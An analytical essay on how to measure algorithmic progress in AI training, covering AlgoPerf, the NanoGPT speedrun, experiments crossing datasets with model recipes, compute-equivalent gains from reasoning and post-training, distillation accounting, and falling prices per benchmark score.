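It is often unclear when training has finished. In one comparison, the error curves of two runs crossed several times, so which run was faster depended on the stopping point. AlgoPerf fixes a target for accuracy on unseen data and measures the time to reach it on standard hardware.

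Results also depend on small details of the workload (the combination of model and dataset). On one image classifier, the optimizer Nesterov had an error of 3.8% and AdamW 4.1%. After a minor change to how the last block of the network samples the image, Nesterov's error rose to 7.3%, while AdamW's was 4.2%. Nesterov's error returned to 3.8% when the learning rate started low and increased gradually. AlgoPerf therefore uses eight workloads, including translation, speech recognition and the reconstruction of MRI scans. It also has altered versions of most of them, and a submission that fails on an altered version loses its result on the original.

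The remaining problem is how to tune the algorithms fairly. Dahl and colleagues tried 100 settings for each of four optimizers. Every setting did at least 16.9% worse on some workload than the best setting for that workload. They conclude that the tuning procedure is part of the algorithm. In their benchmark, entrants submit either a range of settings, from which the organisers draw five to try, or an algorithm that needs no outside tuning, in which case any time it spends adjusting itself counts as training time.

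The score combines the workloads through a performance profile. For each factor τ, let ρ(τ) be the share of workloads on which a submission takes at most τ times as long as the fastest submission. The score is the average height of this curve:

score = (1/3) · ∫ ρ(τ) dτ, for τ from 1 to 4

A submission that is fastest on every workload scores 1. If a rival then halves those times, the first submission's ρ is zero for τ below 2, and its score falls to 0.67, although the algorithm hasn't changed.

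The first competition had 18 entries. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that Distributed Shampoo, another optimizer that works on whole matrices, won among the externally tuned entries. It took about 28% less time than the baseline on average, a speedup of roughly 1.4×. The speedup was about 2.3× for predicting the properties of molecules but only 1.05× for one of the speech models. Schedule-Free AdamW won among the self-tuning entries, taking about 8% less time than its baseline, and was the only entry in that group to beat it.

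These averages are rough because no entry reached the target on all eight workloads, and Kasimbeg and colleagues treated each failure as if the algorithm had succeeded just after time ran out. An entry that got valid results on only four workloads had the third-highest average speedup.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun has a single workload, and each record builds on the one before. Contestants train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss reaches 3.28 on FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. The main track limits the model to about 124 million active parameters per token, the size of the smallest GPT-2. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* lists the early records, and Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, lists those since January 2025. A few of the largest steps, with some early ones identified from *The Automated LLM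 Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), were:

| Changes | Training time | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Better learning rate, rotary position encoding | 45 → 31.4 minutes | 1.43× |
| Muon | 31.4 → 24.9 minutes | 1.26× |
| New activation function, QK-norm and two other changes | 22.3 → 15.2 minutes | 1.47× |
| Lookup table for word sequences, 8-bit arithmetic and several other changes | 67.6 → 39.9 seconds | 1.69× |
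| Hints from a much larger lookup table | 39.9 → 6.7 seconds | 5.95× |

If T₀ is the first time and Tₙ the latest, the factors for all the records multiply to the total exactly, because the intermediate times cancel:

(T₀/T₁) · (T₁/T₂) · … · (Tₙ₋₁/Tₙ) = T₀/Tₙ

Going from 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds is a speedup of about 400 times. Each factor in that total measures a change with all the earlier ones in place, so interactions between changes do not distort the product. The credit for each change still depends on the order of adoption. The total also includes gains from tuning, since the first record came partly from a better learning rate for the baseline.

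The 6.7-second record dates from October 2026. Brunborg used the computer's mostly idle CPUs to build a table of which tokens tend to follow each short sequence. The table was built from 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On test passages from *Moby-Dick* and other works that appear a few times in the table's text, the loss was 0.03 to 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints. Most of the overall gain came from more ordinary phrases.

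This step accounts for 30% of the chain's total on a logarithmic scale, and it is hard to classify. The table contains information from far more text than the model trains on, so the gain comes partly from extra data. A large model trained on trillions of tokens would already have learned many of these continuations and would probably benefit less from the hints.

Some of the other records saved time but not training compute. For example, new versions of PyTorch, the software that runs the training, count as steps in the chain. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates for a series of changes from 2025, with engineering accounting for about 9 of the 28 seconds saved and machine-learning ideas for the other 19. The task in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) removes this ambiguity by fixing the data, batch size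 and architecture and measuring training steps instead of time. Researchers can change only the optimizer and its settings. The baseline is 3,325 steps.

Some evidence suggests that speedrun gains carry over to larger models. *Aster* (2026) cites Muon, which became known through the contest and was then adapted by Moonshot for Kimi K2. Muon's 1.26× gain in the speedrun is also close to the 1.3× that Wen and colleagues measured at a similar size, but their figure fell to 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues used 1.2-billion-parameter models to test three changes related to ones in the speedrun. QK-norm and the ReLU² activation function each added 0.5 points, but neither gain remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A shortcut that passes information from early layers to later ones added 0.2 points, which was within the noise.

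Gundlach is more optimistic about the chain as a whole. The contest's medium track, for models with about 350 million parameters, made most of its progress in one step by adopting the small track's methods. Total gains were similar for models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger for the smaller ones. But all of these models are tiny by current standards, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to scale.

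### How the speedrun gives 1.6× a year

Gundlach used the speedrun to estimate the yearly rate of algorithmic progress with the data and model size held fixed. Before the records of autumn 2026, the speedrun had reduced the compute needed for training by a total of about 30×. The contest began in 2024, but its starting point was a reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, so he treated the 30× as progress from 2019 to 2026. That works out to about 1.6× per year.

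He counted in FLOP, which he had the AI systems Claude and Codex estimate from the contest's records. By these estimates, savings that did not reduce the FLOP count contributed only about 1.1× over the whole contest. The rough estimates for 2025 suggest a much larger share, so the split between compute savings and engineering is still uncertain.

The choice of dates matters more. Contestants made all these gains in about two years, and a 30× gain in two years would be 5.5× a year. Seven years is a more sensible period for ideas the contest adopted from research published between 2019 and 2024, such as rotary encoding, than for what contestants invented or tuned for this one task. The last few records also have a large effect. Using the training time of 6.7 seconds gives about 2.4× a year over seven years, although that figure is for time and includes the extra text behind the hints.

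Gundlach compares his 1.6× with the 1.58× a year from the earlier experiments with LSTMs and Transformers, and calls the match suspiciously close. The 1.58× is the 155× gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP spread over 2012 to 2023. Spread over Forethought's period, 2017 to 2025, the same gain is about 1.9× a year. For 2019 to 2023, the years that both of his sources cover, the experiments imply a total gain of 2.85× and the speedrun implies 6.77×. He suspects that some speedrun gains exploit the particular task or do not scale, and that the experiments missed some real improvements.

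Holding data fixed also leaves out a large part of progress. Gundlach estimates that better data, and better use of it, would multiply the total by about 10, raising the rate to around 2.2× a year. He considers this factor hard to interpret because it relies on a single benchmark and on uncertain information about how OpenAI trained GPT-2.

### Which of these gains can be combined

Of these designs, only the speedrun yields gains that multiply to a measured total. The optimizer comparisons mostly measure alternatives to one another. A lab that gains 1.3× from Muon can't multiply that by the 1.3× from Soap, because it would use only one of them for most of the model's parameters. It could multiply Muon's gain by that of a better activation function, but only after testing the two together with fresh tuning. AlgoPerf scores can't be multiplied, because they depend on which other submissions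 were entered. The training times behind those scores do give ordinary ratios for each workload.

In the tests of Transformer changes, Zhao and colleagues found that QK-norm improved the average score by 0.5 points and selective attention by 0.4, but a model with both improved by only 0.2. The smaller combined gain may be due to noise rather than interference between the two changes, but the result doesn't support adding their separate gains.

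The speedrun's total is valid for one loss target, one dataset and one size of model. To use it for larger models, researchers would have to train the first and latest versions at the larger size and tune both again. Otherwise they would be comparing a method that contestants have tuned for two years with a baseline that nobody has tuned for the new size.

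## Experiments that cross data with model recipes

Most head-to-head tests keep the training text fixed, so researchers can learn little from them about how much progress has come from better data. To measure that, they have to train each model recipe, old and new, on both old and new text. They also need a performance measure that works for changes in both data and recipes, which rules out pretraining loss because it works only for recipes.

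### Why loss cannot rank datasets

A model's loss depends partly on how predictable the text it is scored on is. Suppose a lab trains one model on children's stories and another on physics papers, then scores each on unseen text of its own kind. The story model will probably have the lower loss because stories are easier to predict, even if it has learned less. Scoring both models on the same text would instead favor the one trained on more similar text.

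In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) trained a Transformer and Mamba, which carries forward a fixed-size summary of earlier text, on three text collections. For these and some published models, they plotted loss on web text against loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Models trained on the same data fell close to a single curve, almost regardless of their architecture, size or optimizer settings. Changing the data moved the models to a different curve.

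Two recipes that reach the same loss on the same data should therefore do about equally well on benchmarks, though the sigmoid-attention model that Zhao and colleagues tested was an exception. Models trained on different datasets may score differently even when they reach the same loss.

To compare datasets, researchers therefore have to choose a downstream test, and any test favours some data over others. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study by researchers at Apple, shows how strong this effect can be. Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), scores web pages by their similarity to a benchmark's practice questions and keeps the pages that make up the top 10% of the text. They fitted scaling curves to more than 500 models. For one large web collection, the filter gave an average gain of 4.7× over unfiltered text on ten benchmarks, but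 the gain varied widely between them:

| Benchmark | Gain over unfiltered text |
|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 10.4× |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 9.5× |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 5.2× |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 2.8× |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 1.8× |

The ranking of datasets can even reverse depending on the benchmarks used. When the researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on text from another collection, BETR beat an earlier filter by 66.5 points to 64.8 on the ten benchmarks it targeted but lost by 44.2 to 46.3 on 39 others. Measured against the earlier filter, BETR's dataset would have a compute-equivalent gain above 1× on the first set of benchmarks and below 1× on the second.

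### The argument that most progress is data progress

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in August 2025 that forecasters mislead themselves by splitting progress into compute and "algorithms" instead of compute, algorithms and data. He thinks data accounts for a large fraction of what people call algorithmic progress. In his view, few recent changes to algorithms have had a massive impact. The main exceptions are reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and a training stage between pretraining and post-training, and both depend heavily on data.

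Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model family from 2025 that has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks that benchmarks measure. He compares this to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores, and to a child whose parents have prepared it for one exam since birth. As further evidence that data matters, he points to Scale AI and Surge AI, two data-labelling companies with revenues of around $1 billion each, mostly from AI labs.

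None of this measures data's share of the progress. Training on a larger dataset takes more compute, so the Qwen3 comparison does not hold compute fixed, and spending on labels does not measure how much they improved the models. Millidge acknowledges that he offers no detailed evidence and calls the argument "theoretically just vibes". He also thinks algorithms may have begun to contribute more in 2025, when labs became more willing to change their architectures and optimizers.

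Better evidence that data matters comes from DataComp-LM, a 2024 testbed in which participants get 240 trillion tokens of web text, standard training recipes and 53 tests, and change only the data. The project's own filter, a simple classifier that looks for pages resembling Reddit explanations and instructions written for chatbots, did better than several more elaborate filters. In the Apple experiments, BETR gave a gain of 4.7× over unfiltered text from this pool and 1.8× over the DataComp-LM filter, which implies that the DataComp-LM filter gave a gain of about 2.6× over unfiltered text.

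That gain was also uneven. With 7-billion-parameter models, the DataComp-LM filter raised the average score on the ten benchmarks by 1.5 points. Almost all of the increase came from MMLU and two sets of school science questions, and scores on four of the other seven tests fell slightly. The filter's designers had chosen its example pages by testing candidates against benchmarks, so the filter was partly fitted to the tests.

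*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) looked for the same effect in 56 published models that had only been pretrained. At equal compute, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on similar questions, and both gaps shrank to half a point. Giving the extra training only to older models produced gaps about as large as the original ones.

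This supports Millidge's view of where the gains came from, but makes them hard to express in training compute. On the older models' scaling curve, a lead of 7 or 19 points would look like a large saving in compute. Yet the older models closed the gap with only about 30 million extra training tokens of practice material for MMLU and 200 million for mathematics. The newer data was therefore worth very little compute if the comparison allows this extra training, and a lot if it doesn't.

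*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar result for fine-tuned versions of a mathematics model. These versions scored about 27 points higher than the original on average, but the gap nearly disappeared after reinforcement learning made all the models similarly familiar with the tasks. Models distilled from a stronger model kept an advantage, so familiarity does not explain every gain from data.

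### A grid of seven recipes and seven corpora

To compare the effects of data and recipes directly, Millidge suggested training recipes from 2022 and 2025 on data from each of those years with the same compute. He expected data to have the larger effect. In September 2026, Patel and Han published a larger version of this experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public text collection, or corpus. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and the corpora from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb.

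They trained models at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes and used loss on unseen text from the training corpus to find the best split between parameters and tokens. Every run used the same tokenizer, batch size and passage length. They scored the models on OLMES, which combines ten relatively easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

Patel and Han mainly tuned the learning rate. They searched for good values at five combinations of model size and data, then used a fitted formula to set the rest. For OLMo-2, they used Ai2's published settings for small models. A check at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP confirmed that the learning rates were at or near their best values. They still warn that the gains from recipes are more uncertain than their error bars show, because they could not search over every setting.

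The gains of 12.0× for data and 3.7× for recipes come from fixing the older method's budget at 10¹⁹ FLOP. So a model trained on the 2025 corpus needed about 8.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match one trained on the 2019 corpus with 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Patel and Han's headline figure, the ratio of 3.24 between these multipliers, depends on the length of the period. The yearly gains are 1.51× for data and 1.24× for recipes, a ratio of 1.2. If the same rates continued for twelve years, the ratio would be about 10.5. Data's log share is about 66% for all three periods.

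### Why 12.0× and 3.7× do not make 44×

Multiplying the two gains gives 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44×. But Patel and Han also compared the 2019 recipe on 2019 data directly with the 2025 recipe on 2025 data, and found a joint gain of 1.57× a year. That compounds to about 15× over six years, about a third of the product. Their range for the yearly gain, 1.49× to 1.65×, gives a six-year total of 11× to 20×.

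If the separate gains were both measured from the 2019 starting point, the gain from each change depends heavily on which is adopted first. A lab that switched to the new data first would gain 12.0× and then only about 1.25× from the new recipe (15/12.0). A lab that started with the recipe would gain 3.7× and then about 4.1× from the data. The range for data alone, about 9× to 15×, overlaps the range for the joint gain, so the experiment provides little evidence that the 2025 recipe saves much compute at this scale for a lab that already has the 2025 data.

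Averaging over the two orders, as the Shapley method does, gives about 7.0× for data and 2.1× for recipes. These multiply to 15×, and data's log share rises to about 72%.

A joint gain smaller than the product of the separate gains suggests that data and recipes are partly substitutes, but the shortfall could also occur because the gains depend on scale. The exact rule for combining gains requires measuring the recipe's gain at 8.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, the compute that is sufficient with the new data. If newer recipes help less at small budgets, their gain there would be below 3.7×.

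Patel and Han nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent. Their evidence is a regression on the OLMES scores of all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus:

score = average + recipe effect + data effect

This formula explains 88% of the variance in the scores. The remaining 12% includes both interactions and noise. The figures come from different parts of the experiment:

| Figure | Comparison | Compute budget |
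|---|---|---|
| 12.0× | Corpora of 2019 and 2025 | 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| 3.7× | Recipes of 2019 and 2025 | 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| 1.57× a year | Recipe and corpus of 2019 with recipe and corpus of 2025 | Presumably 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| 88% | All 49 combinations | 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |

The different budgets are probably not the main reason for the apparent conflict. Effects that add up in score do not have to multiply in compute. They do multiply if ten times more compute adds the same number of points for every method. Suppose it adds 6 points. If better data also adds 6 points and a better recipe adds 3, the data is worth 10× compute and the recipe 10^0.5, or 3.2×. Together they add 9 points, which is worth 10^1.5, or 32×, the product of the two.

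Now suppose that the combined method has a steeper scaling curve and loses 7.5 points when its compute falls tenfold. Its compute can fall by only 10^(9/7.5), or about 16×, before its score drops to the old method's. The points still add up at the tested budget, but the joint gain is half the product of the separate gains. Additive scores imply multiplicative gains only if the methods' curves of score against the logarithm of compute are straight and parallel.

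The 88% is also an average over the whole grid, while the joint gain depends on only two of the 49 combinations, the oldest pair and the newest pair. A large interaction in the newest pair would barely change that average. Each cell of the grid comes from a single training run, whereas the scaling curves use at least three random seeds per point. The regression also has twelve adjustable effects besides the overall average, and correcting for them lowers the 88% to about 84%. The direct comparison gives a better estimate of the total compute saving, so 15× is more credible than 44×.

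### How the results might change with scale

A joint gain of 1.57× a year is well below the common estimate of 3×. Patel and Han attribute the difference partly to the small scale of their experiments and partly to what they left out, such as better tokenizers and methods that make finished models cheaper to run. They also expect that benchmarks for coding or problem-solving would give very different numbers.

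The results depend heavily on the test. The Pile, for example, did much worse than OpenWebText even though it is newer. It combines 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary debates, most of which may not help a model answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Patel and Han expect The Pile to overtake OpenWebText at larger scales because it has much more text. They had to extrapolate to calculate its gain, so that figure is more uncertain.

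Data's contribution could shrink in larger models. Patel and Han suggest that small models need carefully chosen text because they have little capacity, while large ones can also learn from messier text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* supports this. The best share of text to keep rose from about 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP to 30% at 10²³, and the researchers fitted the rule

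F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ · C^0.25

where F is the percentage kept and C is training compute. Taken literally, the rule would call for no filtering at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but that is far beyond their experiments. The best share also rose much more slowly when they kept the model's size fixed and trained it on more text, which is closer to how developers train models that many people will use.

The amount of text has the opposite effect. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 10¹⁹ FLOP run needs about 5.8 billion tokens, so OpenWebText's 9 billion are enough. Runs larger than roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP would have to repeat text. The 12.0× therefore mostly reflects the quality of the newer data, while at the frontier its quantity would matter too. The experiment also leaves out synthetic text, expert-written material and other new sources. Most of the corpora are different selections from the same web archive, and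 there is a limit to how much better selection can improve a fixed stock of text.

The recipe's 3.7× is just as uncertain. Gundlach's estimate for the NanoGPT speedrun, which also started from GPT-2, was 30× with the data held fixed. Replacing 3.7× with 30× would cut data's log share from 66% to 42%. This substitution is crude, because the speedrun measures loss and its contestants tuned their methods for one small task. But the conclusion that data contributed most depends on a low estimate for recipes.

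Savings measured at a small budget also don't reflect what Patel and Han consider the main value of work on models, which is preventing the failures that occur as models, passages of text and clusters of chips grow. Millidge develops this idea in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026). One of his examples is QK-norm, which limits the size of the numbers that attention compares. It hardly changes the loss of small models, but he considers it vital for training large ones stably. Another is mixture-of-experts, which he credits with increasing the size of the largest practical models from hundreds of billions of parameters to around 10 trillion.

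He suspects that such bottlenecks usually develop gradually, starting as small inefficiencies that worsen with scale until further growth is practically impossible. The gain from removing one would then be close to 1× at 10¹⁹ FLOP and rise steadily with compute. Once the old recipe can't train successfully at all, the gain has no finite value.

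## Counting post-training, reasoning and systems work

Many valuable changes do not lower the compute needed to reach a given pretraining loss. A model that has learned to use a web browser may predict text no better than before, and a faster way of computing attention produces the same model sooner. Researchers express the gains from some of these changes as an equivalent amount of training compute by measuring performance with benchmarks instead of loss. The estimates depend heavily on which benchmark researchers use and which resources they count.

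### Matching a benchmark score with more pretraining

Davidson and colleagues based many of their 2023 estimates for post-training techniques, including the one for Toolformer, on published results in which a small model with the technique beat a larger one without it. In one case, a model wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second model, called a verifier, picked the one most likely to be right. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier beat a 175-billion-parameter model without one. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26×.

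For some techniques they instead assumed that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. If a technique adds Δ points and a tenfold increase in compute adds s points, then

gain = 10^(Δ/s)

For example, training the verifier on human judgements of every step, not just final answers, added 8 points. Using 200 times more compute had added 20 points, so s was about 8.7 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the gain from the better training was equivalent to using about 8 times more compute.

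The gain covers only pretraining compute, so Davidson and colleagues listed other compute costs separately:

| Technique | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a web browser (WebGPT) | Over 13× on long-form questions | 0.01% | 1× |
| Looking up similar text in a database | Over 43× on one dataset, almost none on two others | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1× |
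| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26× on mathematics problems | 0.05% | 200× |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10× on programming | None | 80× |
| Training on human examples and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900× on following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | 1× |

The 3,900× figure comes from multiplying two gains, 30× from human examples and 130× from human preferences. The 130× comes from a model with 1.3 billion parameters that did better than one with 175 billion. For the product to be right, the 30× would have to hold for the 175-billion-parameter model too, which would then match a plain model with about 5 trillion parameters. Nobody had trained such a model to check. The models were also scored by how often human raters preferred their answers, which is what the training optimised. Davidson and colleagues call the 3,900×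 figure overly optimistic, and suspect that techniques aimed at the same task usually give much less when combined than the product of their separate gains.

A huge gain can also mean that extra pretraining hardly helps on that benchmark. If a technique adds 12 points, its gain is 10× when tenfold compute also adds 12 points, but 10,000× when tenfold compute adds only 3. On one mathematics benchmark, the straight-line method gave a gain of 1.2 million× for fine-tuning a model on cleaned scientific text and taking the most common of its many answers. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these estimates implausibly high.

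The models they compared also differed in other ways. Google's largest PaLM model had trained on too little text for its size, which made it easier for smaller models to match and exaggerated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. Researchers also tend to report the benchmarks that suit their own techniques. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate, but they had more confidence in the overall pattern that techniques which need little compute often improve scores as much as 10 or 100 times more pretraining would.

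### The move to reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely used reasoning model. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the resulting gain in terms of pretraining compute in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models and found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score. They divided this by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, and got a gain of about 9× on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Estimates for other models and for two mathematics benchmarks ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of around 10×. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute.

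Each answer took much more compute, however. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even with extended thinking turned off. Turning it on multiplied the output by another 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times as many tokens. Ho and Berg attribute about half of the gain to reasoning training and half to longer thinking, which for a total gain of 10× would be roughly 3.2× each. But the half they attribute to training includes the benefit of answers that were already two to three times longer, so the gain from training would be smaller at equal length.

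The fitted curve probably underestimates the total gain. Later GPT models had better methods as well as more compute, but the curve attributes all of their improvement to compute. This makes compute look more effective than it was, so matching o1 seems to require less of it.

GPT-4o and o3 show how much the choice of performance measure matters. Their pretraining losses were about equal, so measured by loss, o3 was an improvement of about 1×, or almost no improvement. But GPT-4o scores 128 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)*, and o3 scores 149. Epoch AI puts the original GPT-4 at 126, only about two points below GPT-4o, which was released 14 months later.

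A rough conversion of the 21 points gives a much larger gain than 10×. With the average slope that Ho and colleagues estimated from Llama models, tenfold training compute is worth about 9 points on this index, so 21 points are worth more than 200×. The slopes for individual Llama families give gains from about 100× to 2,200×. These figures are very uncertain, partly because the conversion between two versions of the scale relies on the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Still, they suggest that the estimate by Ho and Berg may be low. Each Llama family has one training recipe, so its slope reflects compute alone, while the GPT curve also includes better methods.

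Reinforcement learning may not account for all 21 points. Ho and Berg think OpenAI may have built o3 on the newer GPT-4.1. OpenAI does not disclose which base model it used, and AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* explains that outsiders have to guess from each model's price and knowledge cutoff. The benefit of reinforcement learning also varies by task. Reasoning models scored at least five points higher on most benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection, but showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of them. OpenAI reportedly found little benefit for personal writing and editing.

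### Changes that training compute describes badly

Some changes don't have a sensible gain on any benchmark, or have several depending on how one counts.

Methods for handling long texts can look harmful or infinitely valuable, depending on the test. Ordinary attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. Suppose a lab switches from training on 2,000-token passages to 100,000-token ones. Each token now takes more FLOP to train on, so if researchers test the model on short passages, they will find a gain below 1×. If they ask about details scattered through a 100,000-token document, the old model can't process most of the text, so no finite amount of the old training would match the new model.

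Training stability is hard to value because researchers usually calculate gains from runs that succeeded. If a run that takes compute C fails at the end with probability p, and the lab restarts it from the beginning each time, the expected compute is

C / (1 − p)

If each attempt at a training run uses compute C and has a 25% chance of failing, one finished run takes 1.33·C on average. A change that prevents the failures is then worth 1.33×, even if it has no effect on the loss of the runs that finish. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* gives the example of MuonClip, a version of Muon that keeps attention scores from growing too large. A training run with it had no sudden jumps in loss over 15.5 trillion tokens. Calculating the gain would require knowing how often such a run fails without MuonClip, and runs of that size are too expensive to repeat just to find out.

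FlashAttention reduces training time but leaves the number of FLOP the same. Suppose attention takes 40% of the time of each training step and FlashAttention makes attention three times faster. The step then takes 0.6 + 0.4/3 = 0.73 of the original time, a gain of about 1.36× in chip-hours and no gain in FLOP. A lab with a fixed number of chips and a fixed deadline can do 1.36 times as many operations, which analysts will usually record as growth in training compute. If they also add FlashAttention to algorithmic progress, they count the same gain twice.

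### Who pays for the teacher in distillation

The gain from distillation depends on whether one counts the compute used to train the larger model, or teacher. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of about 10× for Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that Microsoft researchers fine-tuned on explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca took about 8.2 × 10²² FLOP, including the fine-tuning, and roughly matched the performance of ChatGPT, which Davidson and colleagues guessed had taken ten times as much compute. But they estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute for both teachers is included, Orca's total is about 25 times ChatGPT's, and the gain is 0.04×. The teachers' compute would have to be divided among about 28 models like Orca for each model's total to equal ChatGPT's.

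A company that distils a student model from GPT-4's answers, which it can already buy, can reasonably ignore the compute used to train GPT-4. A lab that trains a teacher model only to distil it has to count all of the teacher's training compute. A lab that also sells access to the teacher falls between these cases, and it has no obvious way to divide that training compute between its customers and the student.

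Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with its reasoning version, R1, understates the gain from reasoning training, because V3 already had some of that gain. According to Ho and Berg, DeepSeek distilled part of V3 from an early version of R1 that it had built on the older V2.5.

### Abilities that pretraining alone cannot provide

A plain language model can't browse the web or run code, no matter how much text it has learned from. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no estimate for many agent programs, such as one that used GPT-4 to plan chemical syntheses and carry them out with laboratory equipment. They suggested comparing agent designs with each other, which gives a finite gain, but only relative to an earlier agent. LATS scored 39 points more than an older agent, ReAct, on a question-answering test. The straight-line method converts this to a compute gain of about 400×, using a rate of 15 points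 for each tenfold increase in compute. That rate came from only two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Even a finite gain may correspond to a training run that nobody could carry out. Ho and Berg note that there isn't enough text to pretrain a model many orders of magnitude larger than today's. Developers could use synthetic text, but this would probably change the scaling curve that the estimate relies on.

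### Why training and inference compute have no fixed exchange rate

Several of these techniques replace training compute with inference compute, the computation used to run the finished model. Whether this saves compute overall depends on how many questions people ask. Suppose a lab can get the same benchmark score in two ways:

- Train a large model with 10²⁵ FLOP that uses 10¹⁴ FLOP per answer.
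- Train a small model with 10²⁴ FLOP that thinks for longer and uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer.

| Number of answers | Total for the large model | Total for the small model | Saving from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 5× |
| 10 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1× |
| 100 billion | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.01 × 10²⁶ | 0.2× |

Longer thinking is worth 10× in every row if we count only training compute. It uses less total compute than the other plan below 10 billion answers and more above that. In general, the two plans break even when the number of answers equals the training compute saved divided by the extra compute per answer.

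The rate at which inference compute can replace training compute also varies by task. In programming contests, a version of DeepMind's AlphaCode with about 300 million parameters and a million attempts per problem beat one with 9 billion parameters and 1,000 attempts. The smaller model took about 100 times less compute to train but used about 33 times more compute per problem, assuming attempts of equal length. On a task where extra attempts don't help, no amount of inference compute would make up for the smaller model's lower training compute.

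A FLOP may also cost a different amount in training than in inference. When a model generates text, chips often spend much of their time moving data instead of calculating. A November 2026 index by Jason Li, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, rates chips for inference by their memory and communication as well as their calculation speed. By this index, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6×.

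### The falling price of a given score

Prices combine these costs in a single unit. *The Price of Progress* multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged for them, with price data from April 2024 to November 2025. For each benchmark, the study then fitted

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ · ln(score / (1 − score)) + β₂ · t

where t is time in years. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in the log price of a fixed score, so the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. The fall of 5× to 10× a year applies to models that were not both dearer and worse than an earlier one. Among all models, prices fell only about half as fast.

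To isolate algorithmic progress, the study looked at open-weight models. Anyone can run these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, the study found that the price of a given score fell about 3× a year. That figure still includes distillation, and it measures savings in running models, not in training them. Developers can lower the price of a given score by training a small model for much longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends, but this raises the training compute.

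Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that costs fell faster, by 13× a year. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games over the previous three years. Scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question with one of OpenAI's o3 models in January 2025, and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

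The 13× is not adjusted for hardware or profit margins, so it should be compared with the earlier study's 5× to 10×, not with its 3×. The two studies also cover different periods and benchmarks. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75× a year, and that the decline slows to 4.7× a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up. If so, part of the early price drop comes from shrinking profit margins rather than falling costs.

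Other ways of measuring prices give much slower declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built an index of the price per token for models of the same quality, which fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 2.1×. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than token prices fell. Roodman and Bye's 13× is probably larger in part because they looked only at the cheapest option for each score.

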